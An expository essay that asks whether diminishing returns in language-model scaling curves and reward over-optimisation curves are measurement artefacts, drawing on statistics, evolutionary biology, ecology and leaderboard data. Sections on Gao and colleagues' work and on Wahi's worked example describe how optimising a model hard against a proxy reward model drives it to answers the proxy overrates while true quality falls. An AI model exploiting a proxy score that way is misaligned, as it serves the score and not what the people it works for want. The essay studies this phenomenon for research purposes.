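# Are the diminishing returns in AI scaling and reward over-optimisation curves measurement artefacts?

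## What flattening means and what would make it an artefact

Scaling curves show how an AI system changes as its developers put more into it. Two of these curves flatten, and both have shaped expectations about where the technology is going. In the first, a language model's prediction error falls as developers use more computing power to train it, but each additional unit reduces the error by less. In the second, the quality of a system's answers rises as developers optimise it harder for an automatic score, then levels off or drops. Every point on both curves contains some measurement error, and certain kinds of error can make a straight line look curved or a curved line look straight. How much of the flattening is a measurement artefact depends on how flattening is defined and where the error enters the measurements.

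### Loss against compute

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. Its loss is a penalty for giving low probability to the word that actually came next, averaged over a great many words. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. Over wide ranges the two follow a power law, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes as

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

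where C is compute, A sets the size of the part of the loss that compute can remove, and the exponent α sets how quickly it goes. L∞ is the floor. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies it with the uncertainty that remains even for the best possible predictor: nobody can know for sure how a stranger's sentence will end.

In an invented example, the floor is 2.0, the loss at the starting budget is 3.0, and α = 0.1. Ten times the compute brings the loss to 2.79, a hundred times to 2.63, a thousand times to 2.50 and ten thousand times to 2.40. The four tenfold steps reduce the loss by 0.21, 0.16, 0.13 and 0.10. The law holds exactly at every point, so the shrinking gains don't mean that anything has gone wrong.

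*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) states that halving the loss above the floor takes 2^(1/α) times as much of the resource, where α is the scaling exponent. For α = 0.1 that is 1,024 times as much, and *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) bases its argument that the current regime is unsustainable on this figure. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) uses OpenAI's 2020 curves, where the exponent for compute was about 0.05, and finds that cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times the compute. Those curves look like steady straight descents only because both axes are logarithmic.

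### Gold reward against optimisation pressure

After the main training, developers adjust a model so that people prefer its answers. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so the developers collect a set of human choices between two answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number called the proxy reward, which stands in for what people want. The developers then adjust the original model to increase the proxy reward its answers receive.

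Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out to measure what happens to real quality in the meantime. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. The proxies were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on comparisons that the gold model had labelled.

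The simplest way to raise a proxy reward is best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This changes the distribution of answers without changing the model. Gao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which does change the model. Results for both methods are usually plotted against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it began. It is the average, over the optimised system's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, and it is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues express their results in terms of d, the square root of KL. As d increased, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

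Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with five possible answers, small enough to calculate exactly. The most common answer makes up half of all draws and is worthless. The best has a true value of 0.90 and makes up 16% of draws. The rarest makes up 0.5% of draws and has a true value of only 0.10, but its proxy score is a perfect 1.00. Everything in the table can be calculated from these numbers and those for the other two answers.

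| Answers drawn (n) | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL by the standard formula | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 3.17 | 2.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 5.93 | 5.25 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 7.32 | 5.30 |

With a handful of draws, best-of-n mostly replaces worthless answers with good ones. But a thousand draws will almost certainly include the rare bad answer, which best-of-n then selects because the proxy scores it highest. These rewards were calculated without sampling or judging any answers, so the fall from 0.68 to 0.10 cannot come from noise.

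### Curvature, shortfall and decline

The two examples flatten in different senses, and ordinary talk of AI "hitting a wall" often has yet another sense in mind.

The loss example shows curvature, the bend that a power law has along its whole length when plotted on linear axes. A shortfall is a result worse than the known power law predicts when extended. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a short note by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, reserves "diminishing returns" for this meaning. In the example, a measured loss of 2.60 at a thousand times the compute would be a shortfall, because the law predicted 2.50. A decline is a peak followed by lower values, as in the gold column of the table.

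Evidence for one kind of flattening is routinely offered as evidence for another. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) plots accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam for language models, against compute. The fitted curve bends towards an asymptote near 95%, and at the high-compute end each tenfold increase in compute adds one or two percentage points. But the leading models cluster along the predicted trend, so the plot shows curvature on a scale that stops at 100%, not a shortfall from the trend. It also doesn't establish whether the underlying loss is still falling at the predicted rate.

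A model can disappoint its developer even when the scaling law holds. In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that an OpenAI model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short of the performance the company wanted. Gwern, commenting under Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns*, answered that severe diminishing returns were not new ("The returns have always diminished, right from the start") and that the rumours mattered only if something had gone wrong beyond the predicted curve. He listed several possibilities: training had broken down; the model had trained normally but predicted text worse than forecast; the company had not scaled up compute by much; the loss was on target but benchmark scores had stalled; or benchmark scores had improved but users were unimpressed. Falling short of the company's hopes is consistent with all of these.

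To establish a shortfall, researchers need to forecast a larger run's result in advance and then compare the two. The forecast has a margin of error, which Zhao and Ren show widens with distance from the runs used to fit it. A result slightly below the forecast may therefore not be a shortfall if the run is much larger than those used in the fit.

A decline can also be predictable. Gao and colleagues used data up to n = 1,000 to choose a formula for best-of-n that includes a peak, then tested it up to n = 60,000. The gold reward followed the fitted formula, so by Gwern's definition there was nothing to explain. Quality still fell, which curvature in a loss curve would not imply, because a power law with a positive exponent never turns back up.

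Writers on reward models disagree about whether a plateau counts as over-optimisation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) depicts over-optimisation as true preference that "eventually saturates or decreases". Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe it as a regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward, which excludes a plateau. The difference matters in their own theory, where the attainable gain has an upper bound that depends on the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of human comparisons. Once the comparisons are the tighter limit, increasing the KL budget no longer raises the bound. A real plateau can therefore appear without a later decline or any measurement error.

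Something similar happens to loss when only one input grows. In Zhao and Ren's plots of Pythia, a family of public language models, the small models level off as training text increases, while the largest, with 12 billion parameters, keeps improving. The small models' plateau is real, but it occurs when data grows and model size stays fixed, so it provides little evidence about what happens when both grow together.

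### Measured value, true value, error

The simplest model of measurement is measured value = true value + error. Error can be random or systematic. Classical error, the random kind that is easiest to handle, averages to zero and is unrelated to the true value, so averaging repeated measurements reduces it. Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to a single question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The gold score is −0.52 at n = 1, rises to 0.48 at n = 10 ("A sponge"), drops to −0.34 at n = 100 with an answer about tornadoes, and reaches 0.55 at n = 30,000 with one about potholes. The score on one question is nearly all error as an estimate of the system's average quality. Averaged over many questions, the gold scores trace a smooth rise and fall.

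Systematic error is in the same direction every time, so collecting more data only makes us more confident in the wrong number. It bends a curve only if its size changes along the curve. If a judge scores every answer five points too high, the whole curve moves up but keeps its shape. If the judge is more generous to longer answers, and answers get longer with optimisation, the curve bends.

Which number contains the error matters just as much. A gain is an outcome minus a baseline. If all points share one baseline, an error in it shifts every gain by the same amount. If each system has its own noisy baseline, systems that happened to score too high at the start will seem to improve less, which looks like flattening. Random error in the outcome scatters the points without moving their average, but the highest of several noisy values tends to be too high (the winner's curse). Aouad and colleagues,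 for instance, take the best n on their grid to be the one with the highest observed gain, so that gain tends to be too high. Random error on the horizontal axis, such as in estimates of how much compute a company used, spreads the points sideways and makes a slope look shallower than it is.

For random error the useful summary is reliability, λ: the share of the variance in the measured values that comes from true differences. Suppose the true scores of a group of models have a standard deviation of 40 points, and each measurement adds classical error with a standard deviation of 20. Variances add, so

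λ = 40² / (40² + 20²) = 1,600 / 2,000 = 0.8.

An error half as large as the true spread therefore makes up a fifth of the variance. If true scores and errors both follow bell curves, a model that scores 50 points above the average has an expected true lead of 40 points, and the other ten are probably luck. Averaging four independent measurements of each model cuts the error variance from 400 to 100 and raises λ to 0.94. But λ also depends on which models are tested, and it drops to 0.5 if the same test is given to models whose true scores spread by only 20 points. It doesn't reflect systematic errors that all the models share.

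### Testing for an artefact

A measurement artefact is a feature of a curve that would vanish if every plotted quantity were measured without error on the stated scale. The scale matters because loss against compute bends on linear axes and runs nearly straight on logarithmic ones, and both plots are correct. The curvature of a power law is therefore not an artefact, although people can reasonably disagree about which scale to focus on. Shortfalls, declines and the estimated size of a bend could all be artefacts.

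Checking whether a flattening is an artefact takes four steps: naming the error, predicting the distortion it would cause, correcting it, and seeing whether the flattening is still there. In Wahi's example, the error comes from the standard KL formula for best-of-n, which is only an upper bound and here overestimates the KL. This error would stretch the right-hand end of the horizontal axis. Between n = 1,024 and n = 4,096, the formula adds 1.39 to the KL while the gold reward stays at 0.10, so a plot would show a long flat stretch. The exact KL rises by only 0.05 over the same interval, because the system already gives the rare answer almost every time. Using the exact KL shrinks the flat stretch to almost nothing. The peak and the fall that precede it stay where they were.

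Real data are noisier, but the same steps apply. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model trained against a proxy reward scored 0.50, then 0.44, then 0.33 on 84 held-out questions as its proxy reward rose. The obvious candidate for a measurement error is chance variation on a small test. A score near one half on 84 questions has a standard error of about 0.05, so the drop from 0.50 to 0.44 might be chance. But chance should also turn about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. On a larger test of 320 questions, after the full training run, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, an imbalance that sampling noise doesn't produce.

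Measurement error can hide a decline as easily as it can create one, so the same check has to be made in the other direction. Suppose the grader of the final answers in Wahi's example shares half of the proxy's mistakes. Measured quality would then peak at 0.74 instead of 0.68 and end at 0.55 instead of 0.10, so most of the collapse would not appear in the plot.

### The proxy's error and the plot's error

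That example contains two kinds of error. The proxy's error about the rare answer causes the system to give that answer. The lenient grader's error comes after the system has answered, so it affects only the recorded score. Correcting the grader would change that score, but the system would still give the same answer.

Showing that a proxy reward is noisy or biased does not show that over-optimisation is an artefact. It comes closer to explaining why the effect is real, although Gao and colleagues prove for one standard case that simple random noise in the proxy lowers the return on optimisation without producing a decline. To show that a decline is an artefact, one has to find a fault in the gold reward, the baseline or the measure of optimisation pressure.

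Wahi calls true reward an idealisation and asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold model captures the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want. When a developer uses a noisy test score to decide which version of a model to release, the noise also affects which version users get, not just the plotted curve.

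## How noise in the starting level makes gains appear to shrink

Plotting each model's gain against its starting score can produce a downward slope even if every model truly improved by the same amount. The slope seems to show that models that started higher gained less, but noise in the starting scores can cause it, because the starting score is also subtracted from the final score to calculate the gain. If a model's starting score is too high by luck, its point lands too far to the right and too low. The reverse happens when the starting score is too low, and enough of these errors together make the points slope downwards.

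### Deriving the bias

Let B be a model's true starting score and e the classical error in measuring it, so that the measured start is B + e. The true gain G depends on the true start with slope s:

G = a + sB + u

Here a is a constant, and u stands for everything else that affects the gain and is unrelated to the start. A negative s means real diminishing returns on these axes. The final score has its own error, f, so

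measured gain = (B + G + f) − (B + e) = G + f − e.

The error in the start has entered the gain with a minus sign. The slope of an ordinary least-squares line is the covariance of the two plotted quantities (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of the horizontal one. If e and f are unrelated to each other and to the true values, the covariance is s·Var(B) − Var(e) and the variance is Var(B) + Var(e). Reliability, λ, is the share of that variance that comes from B. Dividing gives

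fitted slope = λs − (1 − λ).

The λs part is the true slope shrunk towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation or regression dilution. The −(1 − λ) part is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a less extreme one. Fontanari and Santos (2026) treat the two together, although researchers have tended to encounter regression to the mean in clinical trials, where it can be mistaken for a treatment effect, and regression dilution in ecology.

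If s = 0 and λ = 0.8, as in the earlier reliability example, the fitted slope is −0.2. Suppose the average start is 1,000 and every model truly gains 30 points. A model measured at 1,050 has an expected true start of 1,040, so it finishes at about 1,070 and appears to gain 20 points. A model measured at 950 has an expected true start of 960, so it finishes at about 990 and appears to gain 40. The weaker model seems to have improved twice as much, and a reader could easily mistake this for a sign that the stronger model is approaching a ceiling.

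The error in the final score no longer appears in the formula, so it doesn't change the line's slope. *Regressive research*, a critique of experiments on unconscious mental processes, shows the same asymmetry in studies that select participants for low awareness scores and then look at their other score. Setting the error in the awareness score to zero eliminates regression to the mean, while setting the error in the other score to zero does not.

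Adding more models to the plot doesn't reduce the bias, because it depends on λ, not the number of points. More precise measurement reduces the bias by raising λ. Averaging four measurements, as in the earlier example, raises λ to 0.94 and shrinks the spurious slope to −0.06.

Under the formula, noise alone would produce a slope of −(1 − λ), so a fitted slope is evidence of diminishing returns only if it is clearly steeper than that. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction at all* (2025) recommends essentially this comparison, between the uncorrected slope and the repeatability of the experiment (how well repeated measurements of the same thing agree). It argues that unless the repeatability is known, there are no statistical grounds for claiming that a treatment affected high and low starters differently. The same applies to the claim that strong models are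 improving more slowly than weak ones.

### When noise hides flattening

Adding 1 to both sides makes the formula easier to interpret:

1 + fitted slope = λ(1 + s).

If one model starts a point ahead of another, it finishes 1 + s points ahead on average. Noise multiplies this final lead by λ in the fit. If leads grow by a quarter (s = 0.25) and λ is 0.8, the fitted slope is zero, and accelerating gains look constant. If leads disappear (s = −1), there is no final lead to shrink, so the fitted slope is correct whatever the value of λ. Noise of this kind makes the downward slope look shallower than it is only when leads reverse, so that the early leaders end up behind.

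Real flattening can more plausibly go unnoticed if the same error affects both scores. Suppose a grader overrates one model for its house style, by the same amount before and after an upgrade. The error cancels out of the gain but stays on the horizontal axis, so its only effect is attenuation, and the fitted slope is λs. A true slope of −0.30 comes out as −0.24 at λ = 0.8. Plotting gains against the final score creates a different problem, because the error in the final score enters both axes with a plus sign. With the same amounts of noise as before and no true relationship, the slope is +0.2, and the models with the highest final scores seem to have improved most.

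Regression to the mean can occur without measurement error. Kelly and Price (2005), writing about animal behaviour, point out that it occurs whenever the correlation between measurements at two times is less than perfect. Their example is males that fail to find a mate in their first year. These males are less attractive on average than the mated ones, so the regression effect predicts that they will improve more by the second year. Some of that improvement may be real, since an animal can have a bad year. A training run can likewise turn out unusually well for reasons that don't recur in the next run. The smaller gain that follows is real, so perfect scoring would not remove it, but it is not evidence of a ceiling.

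### Beneficial mutations in fitter organisms

Evolutionary biologists had to confront this bias because one of their main findings is that mutations that speed up growth tend to help well-adapted organisms less than poorly adapted ones. They call this diminishing-returns epistasis, where epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. The finding fits Fisher's geometric model, a classic theory in which organisms approach a single best form and have less to gain as they get closer. But researchers use an organism's fitness before the mutation both to judge how well adapted it is and as the baseline they subtract to calculate the mutation's benefit.

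Berger and Postma (2014), in *Biased Estimates of Diminishing-Returns Epistasis?*, re-examined the published evidence and showed that regression to the mean, which few studies had corrected for, produces a similar pattern. They judged the resulting biases "often small" but concluded that the literature had overemphasised diminishing returns, and that comparisons between studies would suffer until researchers made the correction. Comparisons suffer because, under the formula, two laboratories that measure the same organisms with assays of different reliability will get different slopes.

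Schoustra, Hwang and colleagues (2016), in *Diminishing-returns epistasis among random beneficial mutations in a multicellular fungus*, did make the correction. They grew 614 colonies of the mould *Aspergillus nidulans* on rich food and 824 on poor food, and took samples from wherever a colony had spread furthest. Of these samples, 244 grew significantly faster than the ancestral strain and so probably carried a beneficial mutation. The researchers then crossed pairs of mutants with similar benefits, using each mutant only once, and obtained 55 successful crosses. For each cross they calculated

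epistasis = benefit of both mutations together − (benefit of one + benefit of the other).

The result was negative in all but three crosses, so two mutations together nearly always gave less than the sum of their separate benefits. The deficit was larger for mutations with larger benefits.

If a single mutant's growth rate is measured too high, the same error makes its benefit look larger and the epistasis look more negative. When the two single benefits are about equal, epistasis is roughly the joint benefit minus twice the single benefit, so an error in their average shifts the epistasis by twice as much. Mutations whose benefits simply add would then show a slope of −2(1 − λ), where λ is the reliability, or −0.2 when λ is 0.9. An error in the ancestral strain's growth rate would not create a slope, because every cross shares it.

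After Schoustra and colleagues corrected for measurement error, the negative correlations became slightly stronger. Measurement error creates a negative correlation, but errors in the growth rates, including those of the double mutants, also add scatter that weakens it. Correction removes both effects, so the correlation can end up stronger even if the slope of the line becomes shallower.

The fungus experiment also had a systematic error in the outcome that hid some of the diminishing returns, whereas random error in the baseline could have exaggerated them. The spores from each cross were a mixture of the double mutant, the two single mutants and the ancestor, and the fastest type usually set the speed of the colony. If the double mutant grew more slowly than the single mutants, the researchers would mostly have recorded a single mutant's growth instead, so their measurements understated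 how much slower the double mutant was. When they fitted Fisher's model to allow for these hidden cases, it implied that the double mutant was worse than a single mutant in about 16 crosses on rich food and two on poor food.

The pattern can also arise without measurement error. Reddy and Desai (2021), in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, treat fitness as the sum of many interactions between genes, some helpful and some harmful. In their simplest version, every interaction counts as plus or minus one, and a mutation flips the sign of those it touches. An organism with 70 helpful and 30 harmful interactions has a fitness 40 points above neutral. A mutation that touches a tenth of them flips seven helpful and three harmful ones on average, for a net change of −8. In an organism with 60 helpful and 40 harmful interactions, 20 points above neutral, the same mutation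 lowers fitness by 4 on average. Fitter organisms have a larger surplus of helpful interactions for a mutation to flip, so the average effect of a mutation falls in a straight line as fitness rises, at a rate that depends on how many interactions it touches.

That last feature helps to distinguish the model from baseline noise. If noise were the only cause, every mutation tested in the same set of organisms should have the same expected slope, −(1 − λ), because the same baseline errors would affect them all. In Reddy and Desai's model, the slope varies between mutations, and the scatter around each line should depend on its slope in a predictable way. In published measurements of 91 mutations, they found that the predicted relationship accounted for 42% of the variation in scatter. The fit is moderate, but there is no reason to expect baseline noise alone to make mutations differ in this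 way.

### Populations that seem to limit themselves

Ecologists face a harder version of the problem. Many believe that animal populations limit themselves, growing when numbers are low and shrinking when they are high, as food and space run out. The usual evidence for this density dependence comes from comparing each year's growth with the number of animals counted at the start of the year. Nearly every count is both the end of one interval and the start of the next.

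Suppose a herd always has exactly 1,000 animals, but observers miscount it as 1,100 one year and 950 the next. High counts tend to precede apparent declines, and low counts apparent growth. All the variation in the starting level is error, so λ = 0 and the expected slope is −1, as if the herd were perfectly self-limiting. Now suppose a second herd really does fluctuate with the weather but always returns to its normal size within a year. Its true slope is also −1, and counting error doesn't alter it, so we can't tell the two herds apart by their slopes.

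*Estimability of density dependence in models of time series data* (Knape, 2008) describes a closely related problem. When counts contain errors, stronger density dependence is harder to estimate in populations that correct themselves without overshooting. The problem disappears if researchers enter the correct error size into the model. Knape therefore suggests estimating the counting error directly, but cautions that these estimates are also uncertain.

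By 2013 the issue had raised doubts about a general claim in ecology. Thibaut and Connolly (2013) describe an emerging consensus that density dependence is found everywhere in nature, and a challenge to it from analyses that allow for both counting error and natural fluctuations. They re-examined the question by fitting a common population model to records in the Global Population Dynamics Database and to simulated populations whose density dependence they had chosen. The simulations are a sensible precaution, because a method that can't recover a known answer from artificial data is little use for studying real populations.

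People who evaluate language models can usually run the same model through the same test again, or give it a fresh set of questions, and see how much the score changes. This makes their job easier than that of people who count animals, who can't go back and recount last year's herd.

### Catching up on a leaderboard

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) provides a correction for language models. It uses data from LM Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes produce Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. The full dataset covers 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. The analysis uses eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

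Raman and colleagues tested whether developers improve most in the categories where they are furthest behind. Each time a new model replaced a developer's highest-rated one, they measured the gain in each category (the new model's rating minus the old one's) and the gap just before the change (the best rival's rating minus the old model's). They included only developers with at least four such changeovers, and only new models that had been out for at least 56 days, so that their ratings had settled. This left 12 developers, 106 changeovers and 848 pairs of gap and gain. Their regression also used fixed effects to remove a developer's usual standing in a category and anything that affected a whole category in a given quarter.

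Before correction, the coefficient was 0.487: a category in which a developer lagged by ten more points tended to improve by about five more. The old model's rating enters both the gap and the gain with a minus sign, so its error creates a positive relationship. This is the same bias as before with the sign reversed, because a gap is large when the starting level is low. The best rival's error affects only the gap. If V is the variance of the true gaps and β the true coefficient, then

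fitted coefficient = (βV + error variance of old rating) / (V + error variance of old rating + error variance of rival's rating).

LM Arena publishes an estimated error variance for each rating. Raman and colleagues subtracted the average error variances from the top and bottom of this fraction, with an adjustment for the fixed effects, which lowered the coefficient from 0.487 to 0.480. This change of 0.007 is much smaller than the coefficient's standard error of 0.117.

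They say the change is small because the gaps vary much more than the noise in the ratings. That is probably part of the reason, but under the formula, two effects of the errors may also offset each other. The old model's error pushes the coefficient up, while the attenuation from both models' errors pulls it down. If the two error variances are equal and the true coefficient is 0.5, these effects cancel exactly, however noisy the ratings are. The table shows 0.487 corrected for several invented amounts of noise, each given as a share of the variance in the measured gaps.

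| Old model's error | Rival's error | Corrected coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.484 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.478 |
| 10% | none | 0.430 |
| 20% | none | 0.359 |
| 48.7% | none | 0 |

If both sources each contributed 20% of the variation in the gaps, 40% of that variation would be noise, but the coefficient would still barely change. A small correction is therefore weak evidence that the ratings are precise.

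The rows without a rival's error may be the better guide. Raman and colleagues assume that errors average zero and are independent across models and releases. But developers who release models in the same quarter will often face the same leading rival, whose error then shifts all their gaps together. The fixed effects for category and quarter already take out much of a common shift like that. Subtracting the rival's full error variance afterwards would remove some of it twice and leave the corrected coefficient too high. (The old models also became flagships by having high ratings, which favours lucky errors. If the luck was similar for all of them, it would raise the average gain or lower it without affecting the slope.)

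A second check is more informative because it measures the spurious slope directly. Raman and colleagues split 116,257 individual votes randomly in half and calculated ratings from each half. They treated the difference between a model's two ratings as if it were a gain, and regressed it on the gap calculated from one half. Nothing had improved between the halves, so any slope had to come from noise. The slope averaged 0.099 over 20 random splits, with a standard error of 0.038, while the correction formula predicted 0.139. The real coefficient is three to five times as large.

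These votes cover only April to July 2025 and three of the eight categories, plus the overall rating. Each half has fewer votes than the full leaderboard, so its ratings are noisier. But the fixed effects in the main regression remove real differences between models, so noise could make up a larger share of what remains. If the old model's error contributed the same 10% to 14% to that regression, and the rival's error contributed nothing, the corrected coefficient would be between 0.40 and 0.43. This correction is larger than the published one, but most of the catch-up would remain.

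Another of their regressions separates the effect of a developer's own weakness from that of its rival's strength. When an old model was ten points better in a category, its successor was 3.6 points better, so about 0.36 of the starting lead survived. A stronger rival made no clear difference. The reliability of the old ratings, after removing the fixed effects, would have to be as low as 0.36 for noise alone to produce this figure when leads truly persist in full.

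Some of the catch-up could still be spurious even with better ratings. The fixed effects compare each developer with its own average, and the 12 developers have only about nine changeovers each (106 in total). In so short a series, a model above its developer's average must have others below it, which by itself pulls the next release downwards. One version of the regression, which compares categories within a single release and gives a coefficient of 0.949, deserves particular caution because the differences it relies on are small and noise in the old ratings could account for much of them.

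Catching up also doesn't establish diminishing returns to compute. Raman and colleagues show in theory that diminishing returns can let weaker developers close a gap, because the leaders gain less from each further unit of investment. But they say they cannot identify the mechanism from their data. A developer might improve most in its worst category only because it assigned more people to that category.

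The bias would be large if each model had few votes, or if the true coefficient were close to zero, since there would then be no real relationship for attenuation to shrink. It would also grow if the models were closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model on LM Arena fell by 53%. If the spread of true ratings in some group of models shrank by the same proportion while the errors stayed the same size, a reliability of 0.8 would fall to about 0.47. In a plot of gains against starting scores, noise alone would then create a slope of −0.53 instead of −0.2. Returns would appear to diminish much more sharply for strong models than before, even if true gains were still unrelated to starting level.

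## Statistical corrections for measurement error

Researchers who know how noisy their starting scores are can correct a plot of gains against starting scores by inverting the bias formula. Other corrections use different information, such as a second measurement of each starting score. The methods can give different answers from the same data, as in an invented example of eight models, each with two independent ratings before an upgrade and one after.

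| Model | First start | Second start | Final | Gain from first start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,084 | 1,060 | 1,104 | 20 |
| B | 1,028 | 1,052 | 1,040 | 12 |
| C | 1,012 | 980 | 1,012 | 0 |
| D | 1,004 | 1,036 | 1,060 | 56 |
| E | 1,020 | 996 | 992 | −28 |
| F | 964 | 988 | 1,056 | 92 |
| G | 948 | 916 | 1,012 | 64 |
| H | 940 | 972 | 964 | 24 |

As in the earlier reliability example, the true starts have a standard deviation of 40 points and the errors in every rating have one of 20, so λ is 0.8. True gains average 30 points and shrink by 0.25 points for each extra point of true start, so returns really do diminish, with a slope of −0.25. Gains also scatter by about 20 points among models with equal true starts. The errors in the table are exactly uncorrelated with each other and with the true values. This would almost never happen with eight real models, but it ensures that any wrong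 answer comes from the method rather than chance.

Ordinary least-squares regression of the gains on the first starting ratings gives a slope of −0.40, which overstates the diminishing returns by more than half.

### Correcting with a known reliability

Solving the bias formula for the true slope s gives

s = (fitted slope + 1 − λ) / λ.

Here that gives (−0.40 + 0.20) / 0.80 = −0.25, which is the right answer. Blomqvist published this correction in 1977 in terms of the error's share of the variance, k = 1 − λ.

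*Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) tested Blomqvist's correction on simulated children whose true body mass index (weight relative to height) was known. Each cohort had 500 children, followed from age 5 to age 10. The heavier children truly gained more, with a slope of +0.5 for the five-year gain on the starting value. In the noisier version, half the variance in the starting measurements was error, so under the bias formula an uncorrected line would have a slope of −0.25 and make accelerating growth look like diminishing growth. Averaged over 1,000 simulated cohorts, Blomqvist's correction recovered the true relationship.

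The Blomqvist slope is right on average but can be unreliable in a single small dataset. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction at all* finds that it varies so much from sample to sample that the uncorrected slope is more reliable in practice. This is compatible with the findings of Chiolero and colleagues, who used large cohorts and warn that smaller ones would give more variable estimates. The paper also finds that another popular correction, published by Berry and colleagues in 1984, is biased and can produce both false positives and false negatives.

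For the eight models, a researcher who didn't know λ could estimate it from the correlation between the two starting ratings, which is 0.8. But with so few models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is roughly 0.22 to 0.96. Putting the ends of that interval into the formula gives corrected slopes of about +1.7 and −0.38.

A small error in λ can change the conclusion. Suppose gains are unrelated to starting level and the true λ is 0.9, so that the fitted slope is −0.1. The correct adjustment brings the slope to zero. A researcher who assumes that λ is 0.8 gets (−0.1 + 0.2) / 0.8 = +0.125 and concludes that stronger models gain more. Such over-correction would also hide real flattening. For the eight models, assuming that λ is 0.6 reduces the corrected slope to exactly zero.

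Correcting too little is probably the easier mistake to make, because repeated measurements often miss some of the error. In an example from Chiolero and colleagues, several blood pressure readings at one visit don't capture how much a person's pressure varies between visits. Similarly, running a language model twice on the same questions reveals the randomness in its answers but not the error due to which questions happened to be on the test. A λ calculated from those two runs would be too high, so the correction would leave some of the spurious flattening in place.

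### Measuring the start twice

Researchers can avoid the bias without knowing λ by taking a second starting measurement. They calculate each gain from the first rating and plot it against the second. An error in the first rating still makes the gain too small or too large, but it no longer moves the point horizontally. In the example, the slope is then −0.20.

The remaining discrepancy is attenuation from errors in the second rating, which shrinks the slope from −0.25 to λ × −0.25. If the true slope were zero, this procedure would correctly give zero, so it is a good test of whether there is a trend, but it understates the size of a real one.

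Instrumental variables remove the attenuation too. An instrument is a quantity that is related to the true start but has nothing to do with the error in measuring it, and the second rating qualifies. The calculation divides one slope by another:

1. Fit the gain against the second rating, which gives −0.20.
2. Fit the first rating against the second, which gives 0.80.
3. Divide the first result by the second, which gives −0.25.

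The slope in step 2 estimates λ because it measures how much of a difference in one rating reappears in an independent one. If the two ratings barely agree, the divisor is close to zero and the result can vary widely.

Other quantities, such as a score on a different test, could serve as instruments if they are related to the gain only through the starting level. Training compute would be risky, because a developer that spent more on the old model may also spend more on the upgrade.

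Both procedures assume that the errors are independent. Suppose the two starting ratings share a quarter of their error variance, perhaps because the same people voted in both rounds, and this shared error does not affect the final rating. The instrumental-variable slope then becomes −0.29. Blomqvist's correction also gives −0.29 if λ is estimated from the agreement between the two starting ratings, because the shared error inflates that agreement. Chiolero and colleagues warn that shared errors are likely when the two measurements are taken close together in time.

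### Comparing the spread before and after

Oldham suggested in 1962 that researchers compare the change with the average of the start and end scores, instead of the start alone. MRC CBU's *An unbiased method of assessing the influence of baseline on change*, a guide from a brain research unit in Cambridge, explains why this removes the bias. For a start x and an end y, multiplying the difference by the sum gives

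(y − x)(y + x) = y² − x².

The terms that contain both x and y cancel out. When the scores are measured from their averages, the remaining expression compares their variances, so Oldham's correlation is zero exactly when the start and end scores have equal variance. The guide illustrates this with ten pairs of unrelated random numbers. The correlation between the start and the drop from start to end was 0.60, while Oldham's correlation was 0.16, well within the range expected by chance.

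The method is attractive because it doesn't need a value for λ, only the assumption that the starting and final measurements are equally noisy. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* is part of a dispute over whether stroke patients regain a fixed share of the function they lost. It accepts the method's logic but prefers to report the ratio of the two variances directly. In this view, a ratio other than 1 suggests that the starting level and the change are linked in a way that mathematical coupling and regression to the mean cannot explain.

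Chiolero and colleagues object that Oldham's method relates the change to the level halfway through, while researchers usually want to know how the change depends on the level at the start. The distinction matters when true gains vary. In the example, stronger models gain less, which brings the ratings closer together, but the scatter in true gains spreads them out again. Oldham's slope is −0.10, and it would be −0.11 if the ratings had no measurement error. If the true gains scattered by 26 points instead of 20, the two effects would cancel and Oldham's slope would be zero.

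Oldham's method is therefore a reasonable way to test whether models are bunching together, which is a question about their spread. Testing whether a strong model is likely to gain less requires one of the other methods.

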